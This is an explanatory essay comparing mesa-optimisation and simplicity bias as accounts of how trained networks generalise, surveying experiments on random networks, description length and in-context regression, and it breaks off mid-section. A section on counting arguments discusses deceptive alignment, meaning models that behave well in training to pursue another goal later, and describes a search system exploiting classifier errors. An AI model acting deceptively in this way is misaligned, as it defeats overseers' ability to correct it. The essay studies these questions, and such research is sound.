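# Testing whether mesa-optimisation or simplicity bias explains how a trained model generalises

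## The two explanations and how they are related

Mesa-optimisation and simplicity bias are two explanations of how a machine-learning model generalises to inputs that were not in its training data. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, changes the parameters in small steps so that the network's outputs score better on a set of examples or tasks. The procedure does not specify what the network should do on other inputs, yet many trained networks behave in an orderly way even out of distribution, on inputs unlike their training data.

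According to the mesa-optimiser explanation, training has produced a model that searches possible actions or plans for ones that serve an objective of its own, and this search explains how it generalises. According to the simplicity-bias explanation, training has produced the simplest fit to the training data, and the model applies the same simple rule to new inputs, so internal search isn't needed to explain its behaviour. The difference matters for AI safety because a model that searches can find new ways of reaching its objective, some of them harmful, in untested situations. The explanations overlap, since a bias towards simplicity may make training more likely to produce a model that searches.

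### Optimisers and their objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced most of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or policies (rules that map situations to actions) for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones that do well on the training objective, and in that role it is called the base optimiser. If the trained model is also an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek prefix meant as the opposite of "meta", and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole trained network and does not imply that the network contains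 a separate agent.

A bottle cap is not an optimiser under the definition. It keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer searched through possible shapes for one that would hold. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not on its inputs and outputs. Most image classifiers are like the cap, in that training optimised them for low error but they don't optimise anything themselves.

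The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from what a system does, whether or not the system represents it. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from actions, would recover. Everything has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap can be described as having the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues expect a real optimiser to have a more meaningful one, because search pushes its outputs in a consistent direction, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. A network acting as if it wanted something is therefore only weak evidence, on its own, that it has a mesa-objective.

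In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Filan asked Hubinger why mesa-optimisers should be defined by their internal workings, when researchers can barely read the insides of networks and gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent but saw it as a reason to keep the internal definition. Two models, one that searches and one that uses a bundle of heuristics, can behave identically throughout training and then differently in a new situation, so training scores cannot distinguish them. Which of the two emerges depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Nobody can estimate whether those biases favour optimisers without some idea of what an optimiser looks like inside.

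*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still describes a mesa-optimiser as a model that searches for a good answer, for example by planning, instead of memorising a good output for each situation. It notes that training on next-word prediction could also produce one. This contrast leaves out a third possibility, that a model can learn a general rule and apply it without searching or memorising. The simplicity-bias explanation is about models of this kind.

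### Simplicity bias and description length

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes simplicity bias as the inductive bias that makes neural networks fit their training data with simple functions, where a function is the entire mapping from inputs to outputs. Many functions fit any finite set of examples. For instance, y = 2x and y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). At x = 4, the first gives 8 and the second gives 14, and a learner with a simplicity bias will tend to answer 8.

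Simplicity bias can favour the wrong solution. The 2025 paper lists shortcut learning among the cases in which the bias does harm. In shortcut learning, a network relies on an easy cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. An agent that heads for red objects because every door in its training mazes was red could be an example of this, but it could equally be a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective.

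Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to specify a model or a dataset. The theoretical version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the object in a chosen programming language. A string of a million zeros almost certainly has a much shorter description than a record of a million coin tosses. However, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any preference can pass for a simplicity bias in a suitable language. If a training procedure arrives at one function one time in eight and another one time in 1,024, the language can give the first a three-bit code and the second a ten-bit code. When codes are assigned this way, the most probable functions are the simplest by construction, so the claim that training favours simple functions cannot be false. The claim explains generalisation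 only if researchers fix the measure of complexity before they look at what a network has learned.

Simplicity bias concerns which function training selects, while mesa-optimisation concerns how the trained network computes that function. For example, a network could find the shortest route between two marked points on a street plan by exploring routes and comparing their lengths or, for a small enough set of plans, by looking up stored answers. The outputs would be the same. A function's simplicity is also not evidence against search. A short search program is itself a short description of the function it computes, so that function is simple by this measure.

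### Search as compression

Hubinger and colleagues went further and argued that simplicity bias is a reason to expect mesa-optimisers. Some tasks need a very complex policy. Base optimisers favour simple models, so they will tend to find compressed versions of such policies. A mesa-optimiser is one such version, because its parameters have to encode only a way of finding good actions, not the actions themselves.

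Their illustration is a task with a single, very long maze. If the correct path passes 10,000 junctions with two ways to turn at each, a list of the turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that explores any maze systematically and backs out of dead ends might fit in 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at eight bits a character, however long the maze is. A base optimiser that strongly favoured short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver even though training contained only one maze. The list and the solver would get the same training score, but the list would be useless on a second maze.

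Despite this saving, the solver takes longer to run than the list, because it has to explore dead ends while the list gives each turn immediately. Hubinger and colleagues therefore also proposed the converse, that a penalty on running time should push the base optimiser to do the work in advance and store the results as heuristics. Memory reduces the effect of this penalty, because a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, has more time to finish a computation than a network that must answer in one pass.

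So it matters a lot which penalty real training resembles. Ivan Vendrov took this up in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), the main reply to the compression argument. Description length ignores computation, so a program that runs for billions of years can count as simpler than one that finishes in a millisecond. A neural network has a fixed amount of arithmetic and memory for each output, and whatever it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage, if it favours them at all. He allows an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where no shortcut competes with search and simplicity could be enough to favour it.

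A commenter answered that simple behaviours correspond to more parameter settings than complicated ones, so training from a random start is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that networks generalise because gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, which measures a function's size, not the length of any program. This factual disagreement exposes a gap in the compression argument, because evidence that training tends to find functions that are simple in one sense does not show that it tends to find short algorithms.

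The compression argument for search is somewhat weaker for transformers, the architecture of current language models, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) accept that search can act as compression (a short program that looks ahead could replace a whole book of chess openings) but point out that a transformer's layers do not share weights. A routine that search needs repeatedly, such as one that evaluates positions, must be learned separately in each layer that uses it, which lengthens the description of the search algorithm. Search also has to meet a condition that Hubinger and colleagues call reachability, meaning that training can actually find it. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and half a search algorithm may not improve the model at all. Training could then miss a short and excellent program because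 no path of steadily better models leads to it.

Even a strict penalty on computation might not rule search out. The 2019 paper speculated that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger later argued against this in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* If the fastest way to solve a large family of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these training examples" is to run a learning algorithm, the smallest circuit for the whole family will contain that algorithm, and with it a search over models. A commenter objected that a faster program would store the right policy instead of learning it. Hubinger replied that storage grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm needs about the same resources for each one.

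### A toy model of when search pays

The number of tasks is also what drives the one piece of mathematics in the 2019 argument. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation power in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so that ten bits pick out one candidate from 1,024. Training has a limited supply of this power and can spend it in two ways: on tuning stored heuristics, or on building a model that searches for itself. The best split is

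x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

in which

- N is the number of different situations in the training environment, each of which needs a completely different policy;
- P is the total optimisation power of the base optimiser, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps;
- x is the optimisation power that the trained model applies by its own search, each time it meets a situation;
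- f(x) is the part of P that it takes to build a model capable of x bits of search;
- x* is the value of x that makes the bracket, the total power brought to bear on each situation, as large as possible.

The optimisation that training does not use to produce search, P − f(x), goes into heuristics. These must cover all N situations, so P − f(x) is divided by N. The model's own search, x, is not divided because all of it applies to the situation at hand.

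With the invented values P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x, x is at most 100, because f(x) cannot exceed P. If N = 5, a model without search gets 1000/5 = 200 bits per situation from stored heuristics. A model with full search has nothing left for heuristics and gets 100, so stored heuristics do better. If N = 50, heuristics alone give only 1000/50 = 20 bits per situation, while full search still gives 100. The switch comes at N = 10, where every split between search and heuristics gives 100 bits.

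The outcome is all-or-nothing because the optimisation required rises linearly with the amount of search. If each extra bit of search requires more optimisation than the last, say f(x) = x²/10, the best choice at N = 5 is x = 25, for a total of 212.5 bits compared with 200 without search. The best x then grows with N until it reaches the same ceiling of 100 at N = 20. With these numbers, the best model is often a mixture of search and heuristics.

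Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and two of its assumptions bear directly on the choice between the explanations. They assume that f(x) is independent of N, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same in every environment, and that every situation needs its own policy. If one rule instead handled 40 of the 50 situations in the example, training would have only 11 policies to tune, heuristics would get about 91 bits each, and search would have only a narrow advantage. With a few more shared rules, heuristics would have the advantage. Even a very large number of training tasks can therefore favour heuristics, provided a simple rule covers most of them.

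The formula does not include description length. The model describes how much a given amount of training effort can achieve, so variety in the training tasks and a bias towards short descriptions are separate pressures towards search, and an experimenter could vary one without the other. Later writers tend to combine the two pressures and to state them with more confidence. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, presents compact algorithms, diverse environments and tasks that require planning as converging pressures that make mesa-optimisation likely in capable systems. The 2019 paper presented the same points as hypotheses and described its own work as "still only speculative".

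### Four combinations and one testable contrast

Since simplicity and search are different properties, a trained model can have either, both or neither.

| | No internal search | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | Rules for perfect play at tic-tac-toe | A general maze solver |
| **Long description** | A table with a separate stored answer for every input | Tree search guided by a large learned evaluation of positions |

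Three of the examples come from Hubinger and colleagues. The fourth resembles the chess and Go programs they discuss, in which engineers wrote the search by hand and training supplied the heuristics. Those programs are optimisers by design, so they are not mesa-optimisers, but they show that a system that searches can still take many bits to describe.

The maze solver is simple and it searches, so evidence that a network learned something simple cannot decide between the two explanations. The stored table matters less because it has no answer for inputs it has not stored, so it cannot account for orderly behaviour out of distribution. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether the behaviour comes from internal search or from a simple heuristic policy, which maps situations to actions without comparing candidate plans.

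These two possibilities differ in ways we can observe. A heuristic policy responds to cues even when doing so is no longer useful. A searcher should change its plan when the consequences of its candidate plans change, within the limits of what it can foresee. Its network must also represent candidates in some form and contain something that scores them. If a causal intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the network's activations (its intermediate values) or weights, alters those scores, it should also redirect the behaviour.

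### What counts as search

Researchers disagree about where heuristics end and search begins. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training programme's winter 2022 cohort, compares networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through a tree of moves and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. The essay predicts that networks contain a messy stack of such heuristics mixed with fragments of search, because a network with n layers could fit in only about n steps of a textbook tree search and would do better with shortcuts. It argues that mesa-optimisation is a matter of degree and that current models already do some of it. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that still rated above the best human players with its tree search switched off, but acknowledges that this result does not show whether the network was simulating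 moves internally or just had very good heuristics.

Vendrov defines search more narrowly, as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best. The more candidates it considers, the more search-like it is. John Wentworth, whose own version of the compression argument Vendrov had criticised, objected in the discussion that this describes only an inefficient kind of search. Wentworth counts any process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, which people do mostly through subproblems and analogies, considering few complete candidates. Vendrov replied that this would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a system of linear equations directly and never considers a wrong answer. Part of the disagreement over whether training favours search is therefore about what "search" means. General problem-solving could justify the resources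 it uses in a network where listing candidates would not.

Abram Demski would drop the requirement of search. In *Selection vs Control* he notes that the 2019 definition covers selection, which compares candidates, but leaves out control, which steers towards a result as a thermostat does. His *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a continuum from brute-force search through Newton's method and decision trees to lookup tables, and proposes the term "mesa-controller" for any of them that steers effectively. He argues that two systems equally effective at reaching a bad outcome are equally worrying, whatever they compute internally. Richard Ngo complained that this broader definition includes every highly competent policy.

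Demski's broad category makes sense for someone concerned with harm, but it cannot help choose between the two explanations, because an effective heuristic policy would count as a mesa-controller, leaving nothing to test. The 2019 definition keeps the question testable but leaves borderline cases. For those, reporting how many candidates a network compares, and how much of its behaviour depends on the comparison, is more informative than insisting on a yes-or-no answer.

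Even then, a search may be hard to recognise. NicholasKees and janus note that a chess player can search over threats to be met rather than over moves, so an investigator who looks only for candidate moves could wrongly conclude that there was no search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* does make predictions, including one about the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Programmers have standard recursive and step-by-step methods for solving it. The essay predicts that networks trained on small versions of the problem will rediscover neither method and will use heuristics that only partly resemble them, and it makes the same prediction for networks trained on mazes or chess. In the discussion below the essay, an author added that finding the step-by-step method inside such a network would change their view "quite a bit".

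## Measuring simplicity bias in networks and predicting from it

Researchers can measure a network's simplicity bias before training it. They set all its parameters at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. If simple functions turn up more often than complex ones, the bias must come from the network's architecture (its arrangement of layers and connections) and the method of drawing the parameters, because gradient descent has not yet started.

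### Drawing networks at random

Mingard, Rees and colleagues ran this experiment in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using functions that take seven binary digits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 zeros and ones describes it completely. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer network and computed the complexity of each resulting list with a Lempel-Ziv measure. Like zip compression, this measure uses repetition, so a list with many repeated stretches has a low value. It stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly.

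Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones, roughly according to

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

where P(f) is the probability that a random network computes the function f, and K(f) is the complexity of f in bits. Each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. The number of functions with a given complexity, however, roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel. A random network is then about as likely to compute some function of low complexity as some function of high complexity, whereas a random choice from the full set of functions would almost never produce a simple one.

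A slightly weaker bias would not be enough. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the functions of 100 bits would together be 512 (2^9) times as likely as the functions of 10 bits.

Research from 2018 had already found the exponential pattern, but nobody could weaken the bias, so the good generalisation of these networks might have come from some other property. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution in networks whose units use tanh, an activation function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The same change makes hardly any difference with the more common ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The weakly biased tanh networks still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function, but this was not enough to outweigh the much larger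 number of complex functions.

The experimenters then trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks generalised much better. They typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the weakly biased networks learned more complex ones. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

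The outcome could even be predicted without training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 10%, this is 35% for ten examples and about 0.1% for 64. Multiplying such probabilities by the frequency of each level of complexity in random networks gave a distribution that matched the complexity of the functions trained networks found well. A 2021 study had reached a similar conclusion by comparing trained networks with random ones that happened to fit the same data. To a first approximation, training and random sampling found the same functions with the same probabilities.

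These results are good evidence for the simplicity-bias explanation of ordinary generalisation, and for low path dependence, meaning that the course of training has little effect on the final function. They are weaker evidence about behaviour out of distribution, because the 64 test inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs. Mingard and colleagues also found the same pattern in two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, although the networks were too large for the full calculation. They suggest that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from further biases that the training procedure adds.

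### How the bias depends on the architecture

Changing a network's activation function can weaken its simplicity bias, so the bias is not a fixed property of neural networks. Work from 2024 on untrained networks traced it to ReLUs and other common components, including residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues used this dependence to study when the bias helps. They optimised new activation functions, each made of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve the network's accuracy on data held out from training.

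On four standard image-classification datasets, the new activation functions barely helped. One that started as a ReLU turned into something very close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten categories, the new activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap. Tables often contain columns such as the day of the week, where a small change in the input can change the correct answer abruptly, and ReLU networks are slow to learn such jumps.

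Complexity here meant total variation, which is how much the network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs. On one of the image datasets, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same complexity, so the activation functions must also have changed some other aspect of the inductive bias. Swapping activation functions to weaken the simplicity bias may therefore have other effects too, so if the network then searches more or less, that would not by itself show that simplicity was the cause.

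### Bits for the model and bits for the data

Random networks show which functions are common before training. They do not tell us when a network with more data will give up a simple function for a more accurate one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, address this by treating learning as compression. Imagine that a sender must transmit the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels, and then only the corrections that the model makes necessary. The total cost is

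J = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

in which L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for the input x. The sum runs over all N training examples. A model that gives the correct label a probability of one half costs one bit for that example, while one that gives it a probability of 95% costs only 0.07 bits. If a network behaves like an ideal compressor, it will learn the model with the lowest total.

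The cost of the model is paid once, but the cost of the data grows with every example. Suppose that a shortcut costs 100 bits to describe and 0.20 bits per example, while the intended rule costs 600 bits and 0.05 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut costs 300 bits in total and the rule 650. With 10,000, the shortcut costs 2,100 bits and the rule 1,100. The two totals are equal when

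100 + 0.20N = 600 + 0.05N

which gives N = 500/0.15, or about 3,333 examples. Below that number an ideal compressor uses the shortcut, and above it the rule. More varied training data can bring the switch forward. If the shortcut failed more often and cost 0.55 bits per example, the switch would come at 1,000.

To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least five. They added two artificial cues to the images, a colour and a column of black and white pixels at the right edge, which they call a watermark. They then estimated each cue's description length by training a network on growing amounts of data in which all the other cues were shuffled. At each stage they recorded how many more bits it took to encode the next block of labels with this network than with a fully trained one. The sum of these extra bits is the description length,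 so a cue that a network learns from a few examples counts as simple. From these lengths they predicted the dataset size at which networks should switch cues. Finally, they trained new networks on the complete images and identified the cue each one used by shuffling one cue at a time and measuring the drop in accuracy.

In one experiment, colour matched the correct answer in 75% of the images, while the shape of the digit always determined it. According to the formula, encoding the answer takes about 0.81 bits per image given colour alone and none given a perfect reading of the shape, but shape takes longer to learn. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more.

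In another experiment, more data instead made the networks less reliable. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Colour followed the resulting label, but its meaning was reversed in half of the images, which made it useless alone. A watermark on each image showed which meaning applied, so colour and watermark together gave the label exactly. To use them, a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns. The networks used shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to colour and watermark when they had a lot, even though watermarks would be no help on images from a new source. With moderate data, a bias towards simplicity had protected them from a complicated, unreliable cue.

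The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings, which varied the noise and the number of watermark patterns. The main discrepancy was that networks moved gradually from one cue to another, while the formula predicts an abrupt change. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating each description length requires many complete training runs. The measure is also slightly circular, since it bases simplicity on how fast the same kind of network learns. The prediction could still have failed, because a network might learn a cue quickly when it is the only one present but ignore it when there are others.

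The thresholds would be different for a network already trained on other data. Marty and colleagues suggest that such a network in effect already contains part of the description of a complex solution, so it could adopt that solution after far fewer new examples. A language model given a short period of additional training therefore may not learn something simple from scratch.

### From simple functions to internal search

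The 2019 argument that search is a compressed form of a complex policy requires a bias towards short algorithms. In the experiments above, Mingard's group measured repetition in a list of outputs and Marty's group measured speed of learning, rather than the length of an algorithm. Both measures can differ greatly from the length of the shortest program. For example, a few lines of code can generate a long sequence of digits that looks random and has a high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

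Similarly, a search program that finds good chess moves may be short, but moving a single pawn can change the best move completely, so a table of the program's answers would show little repetition. A bias towards repetitive outputs could then make a network less likely to learn the function that this program computes. On a task where the best action changes smoothly with the situation, the same bias might favour search or have no effect on it. The measured bias supports the compression argument only where short search programs also produce outputs that networks learn easily.

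We can extend the invented example with a planner that searches and predicts exactly as well as the intended rule, at 0.05 bits per example. If the planner takes 400 bits to describe, it needs fewer total bits than the rule at every dataset size and fewer than the shortcut beyond 2,000 examples. If it takes 900 bits, the rule needs fewer total bits at every dataset size, and an ideal compressor never uses the planner. The compression account can therefore favour either explanation, depending on the planner's description length, which the experiments with coloured digits did not estimate. Although an experimenter can isolate a cue by shuffling the colours in an image, no similar operation isolates an algorithm. That would require something like a set of training tasks that a network can solve only by search.

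This partly answers Vendrov's argument that gradient descent does not select for inner search. For small networks, the random-network experiments support the commenter's reply that simple behaviours correspond to more parameter settings, but they do not support the further step from simple behaviours to short algorithms. Vendrov's contrast with evolution is also still relevant. Evolution has to find compact descriptions because a genome is small compared with the brain it helps to build, whereas current networks have far more parameters than they need and face no such bottleneck. Vendrov acknowledged that future training methods might create one, for example if many distant computers had to share updates over slow connections.

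The 2024 work on untrained networks led to another exchange, on a forum, about whether the bias counts against mesa-optimisers. One participant argued that networks that generalise well favour functions about as complex as the one they are meant to learn, rather than the simplest functions. On this view, a mesa-optimiser would be unlikely to match the complexity of the training data unless the data already described an optimiser. The other participant replied that the architecture only has to favour simpler fits over more complex ones for training to arrive at the simplest function that fits, whatever its complexity. He added that many mesa-optimisers can probably be described much more briefly than the training set, which would count in their favour.

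The results of Mingard and colleagues partly support both sides. The strength of the initial bias affected whether networks found functions that were simpler or more complex than the target, so the match between bias and target matters. As the training set grew, though, the complexity of the functions they found became concentrated around that of the target. But neither participant's conclusion about mesa-optimisers follows. The argument against mesa-optimisers infers the complexity of an algorithm from the complexity of the function it computes, but a network can compute a function of the right complexity with or without search. The argument in their favour compares the length of a program with the length of a dataset, when it should compare the program with a heuristic policy that fits the same data.

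### Counting models and counting goals

A related dispute is about which objective a mesa-optimiser would have. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk, is about models that behave well in training only because doing so serves some other objective later. Such a model behaves identically in training to one with the intended objective, so which one training produces depends on its inductive biases.

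Hubinger considered whether path dependence in training is high or low. If it is low, training finds the simplest fit almost regardless of its course. As evidence for high path dependence, he noted that separate fine-tuning runs of BERT, an early language model, on the same data had produced models that generalised very differently. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited the comparison of trained and random networks by Mingard's group, and grokking, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task for a very long time eventually learns the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

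Part of his argument for deception in that world was that there are more ways to specify a deceptive model than one with the intended objective. The intended objective is fairly specific, while a deceptive model can have almost any goal, provided it works out that behaving well in training will help it achieve that goal. Hubinger also divided a model's complexity into that of its world knowledge, its search procedure and its mesa-objective, and took the mesa-objective to be the part that differs between the two kinds of model. A critic objected that a deceptive model also has to work out what training rewards, so it needs the same information about the intended objective, and that a model pursuing that objective needs little more than a pointer to it.

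Whoever is right, every model in the comparison has a search procedure and a mesa-objective. So we could use the argument to predict which mesa-objective to expect if training produces a mesa-optimiser, but not whether training will produce one instead of a heuristic policy.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacked this way of reasoning with a parody. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gets most of the others wrong. Counting these functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but it generalised. Networks can represent the bad functions too, since other researchers had deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly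 and did no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one.

Hubinger replied that they should have counted programs or parameter settings, many of which compute the same function. Suppose a program has 20 bits, and one function needs 8 of them to have particular values while another needs 12. The remaining bits can take any value, so 4,096 programs compute the simpler function and only 256 compute the other. Counting programs therefore weights functions by their simplicity, and it predicts that networks will generalise.

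This answers the parody, and the random-network experiments are in effect a count of this kind. A counting argument about deception then requires an estimate of how many parameter settings lead to deceptive models and how many to honest ones, and Hubinger acknowledged that we do not understand the parameter space of real networks well enough to make one. Another participant asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. It seems to add nothing, because the weights already determine the result. The random-network experiments sorted networks by the functions they computed, not by whether they searched, so they do not provide weights for mesa-optimisers.

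Belrose and Pope also parodied the appeal to simplicity. An overfitting network could give the same answer to every problem outside its training set, which sounds simpler than adding correctly. This parody is less successful because a complete description of that function has to list the 992 training problems, which would take thousands of bits, while a rule for addition needs no such list.

A different argument in the same essay matters more for the mesa-optimiser explanation. A hospital system might ask a language model for many possible treatment plans and choose the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This system searches, and it has an explicit objective. But as it considers more plans, it will probably find ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Its behaviour depends on which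 plans the language model proposes and on the classifier's mistakes, so describing its objective as "avoid malpractice suits" would predict its actions badly. Finding a search process inside a network is therefore not enough to confirm the mesa-optimiser explanation, because the objective used in the search must also account for what the network does on new inputs.

### Whether simplicity is too elastic

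Any preference can look like a simplicity bias if it is described in a suitable language, and this problem affects all the arguments above. Belrose and Pope raise this objection against the claim that deceptive models are simpler. In a forum discussion, Belrose expected the bias of neural networks to be unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity, the quantity that Mingard's group was trying to approximate.

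*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) develops the objection in most detail. Classical learning theory proves that a learner which chooses from a simple class of models will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. A class is simple in this sense if its members cannot fit arbitrary data, which has little to do with how simple each member looks. For example, the curves y = sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet for suitably chosen points some value of α can reproduce any assignment of two labels. Modern networks can fit randomly labelled images, so their class of models is not simple in the classical sense.

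Newer explanations, including the one from Mingard's group, therefore refer to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to good generalisation. They also treat the choice of description language as an assumption about which models are good.

The remedy is still to choose the measure of simplicity in advance. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, use the sum of the squares of a network's parameters. They trained a small network to return three numbers unchanged, using inputs near four corners of a cube, and it also gave correct answers near the other four. They then trained alternative networks to be correct near the original corners but wrong near the others, and the sum was consistently larger for these networks. This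 supports the claim that the first network's behaviour on new inputs was the simplest fit by the chosen measure, at least compared with the alternatives they built.

The measures used in the experiments are not interchangeable, so a prediction has to name one.

| Work | Measure | A function is simple if |
|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | Lempel-Ziv complexity | its list of outputs is repetitive |
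| *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* | Total variation | its output changes little between training inputs |
| Marty and colleagues | Extra bits needed during learning | a network learns it from few examples |
| Ge and colleagues | Sum of squared parameters | a network can compute it with small parameters |

Once the measure of simplicity is fixed, the claim can be shown to be false. If a network consistently relied on a cue that took longer to learn instead of an equally accurate one that was quicker to learn, this would count against the account of Marty and colleagues, even if someone later redefined simplicity to fit the result.

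The simplicity-bias explanation is meant to predict what a model will do on new inputs, including when the model is wrong. For example, a simplicity measure chosen in advance could predict that a network will learn to classify digits by colour and then fail when the colours change. Choosing the measure in advance does not provide the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues ask for, because it gives no reason why simple models should be correct, but predicting a model's behaviour does not require that theorem.

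## Transformers trained on regression: do they run a learning algorithm?

Measures of simplicity can help predict which function a network will learn, but they don't reveal the algorithm it uses to compute that function. Linear regression is a good task for studying the algorithm because there are several well-known ways to solve it, and we can work out how each one behaves on any input. If a trained network runs one of them, it should behave the same way, even on inputs unlike its training data.

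### Learning a rule from a prompt

Each prompt is a list of pairs (x, y) followed by one more x, and the network has to predict the missing y. Each x is a list of numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them, y = w · x. The weights w stay the same within a prompt but change from one prompt to the next, so the network has to infer them from the pairs. Suppose a prompt contains (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 1, followed by the query (1, 1). The pairs show that w = (2, 1), so the answer is 3. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its input to adapt its predictions without changing its parameters.

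The standard method is ordinary least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the pairs. If the data contain no noise and each x has 20 numbers, 20 examples are normally enough to find w exactly. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported that a transformer trained on this task came close to least squares, with a normalised squared error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares had zero error from the twentieth example on. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that the predictions of trained transformers closely matched those of gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the weights small. These methods often give similar answers, so a match in outputs is weak evidence about which of them, if any, a network runs.

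### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) provided stronger evidence in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* by comparing the weights of trained networks with weights they had worked out by hand. Their construction uses one attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. Each position produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies one position's query by every position's key to get a score for each, then adds up the values, each multiplied by its score. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves this step out.

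Gradient descent on the regression task starts with a guess for w, such as all zeros, and moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With N examples and a step size of η, the first step gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for a query input x_q is

w₁ · x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

Linear attention can compute the second formula. The final position uses x_q as its query, and each example uses xᵢ as its key and yᵢ as its value. The layer adds up the values, weighted by their scores, and multiplies the sum by η/N. In the example above, the query (1, 1) has a score of 1 with each input. If η = 1, the prediction is ½(2 + 1) = 1.5, half the correct answer of 3.

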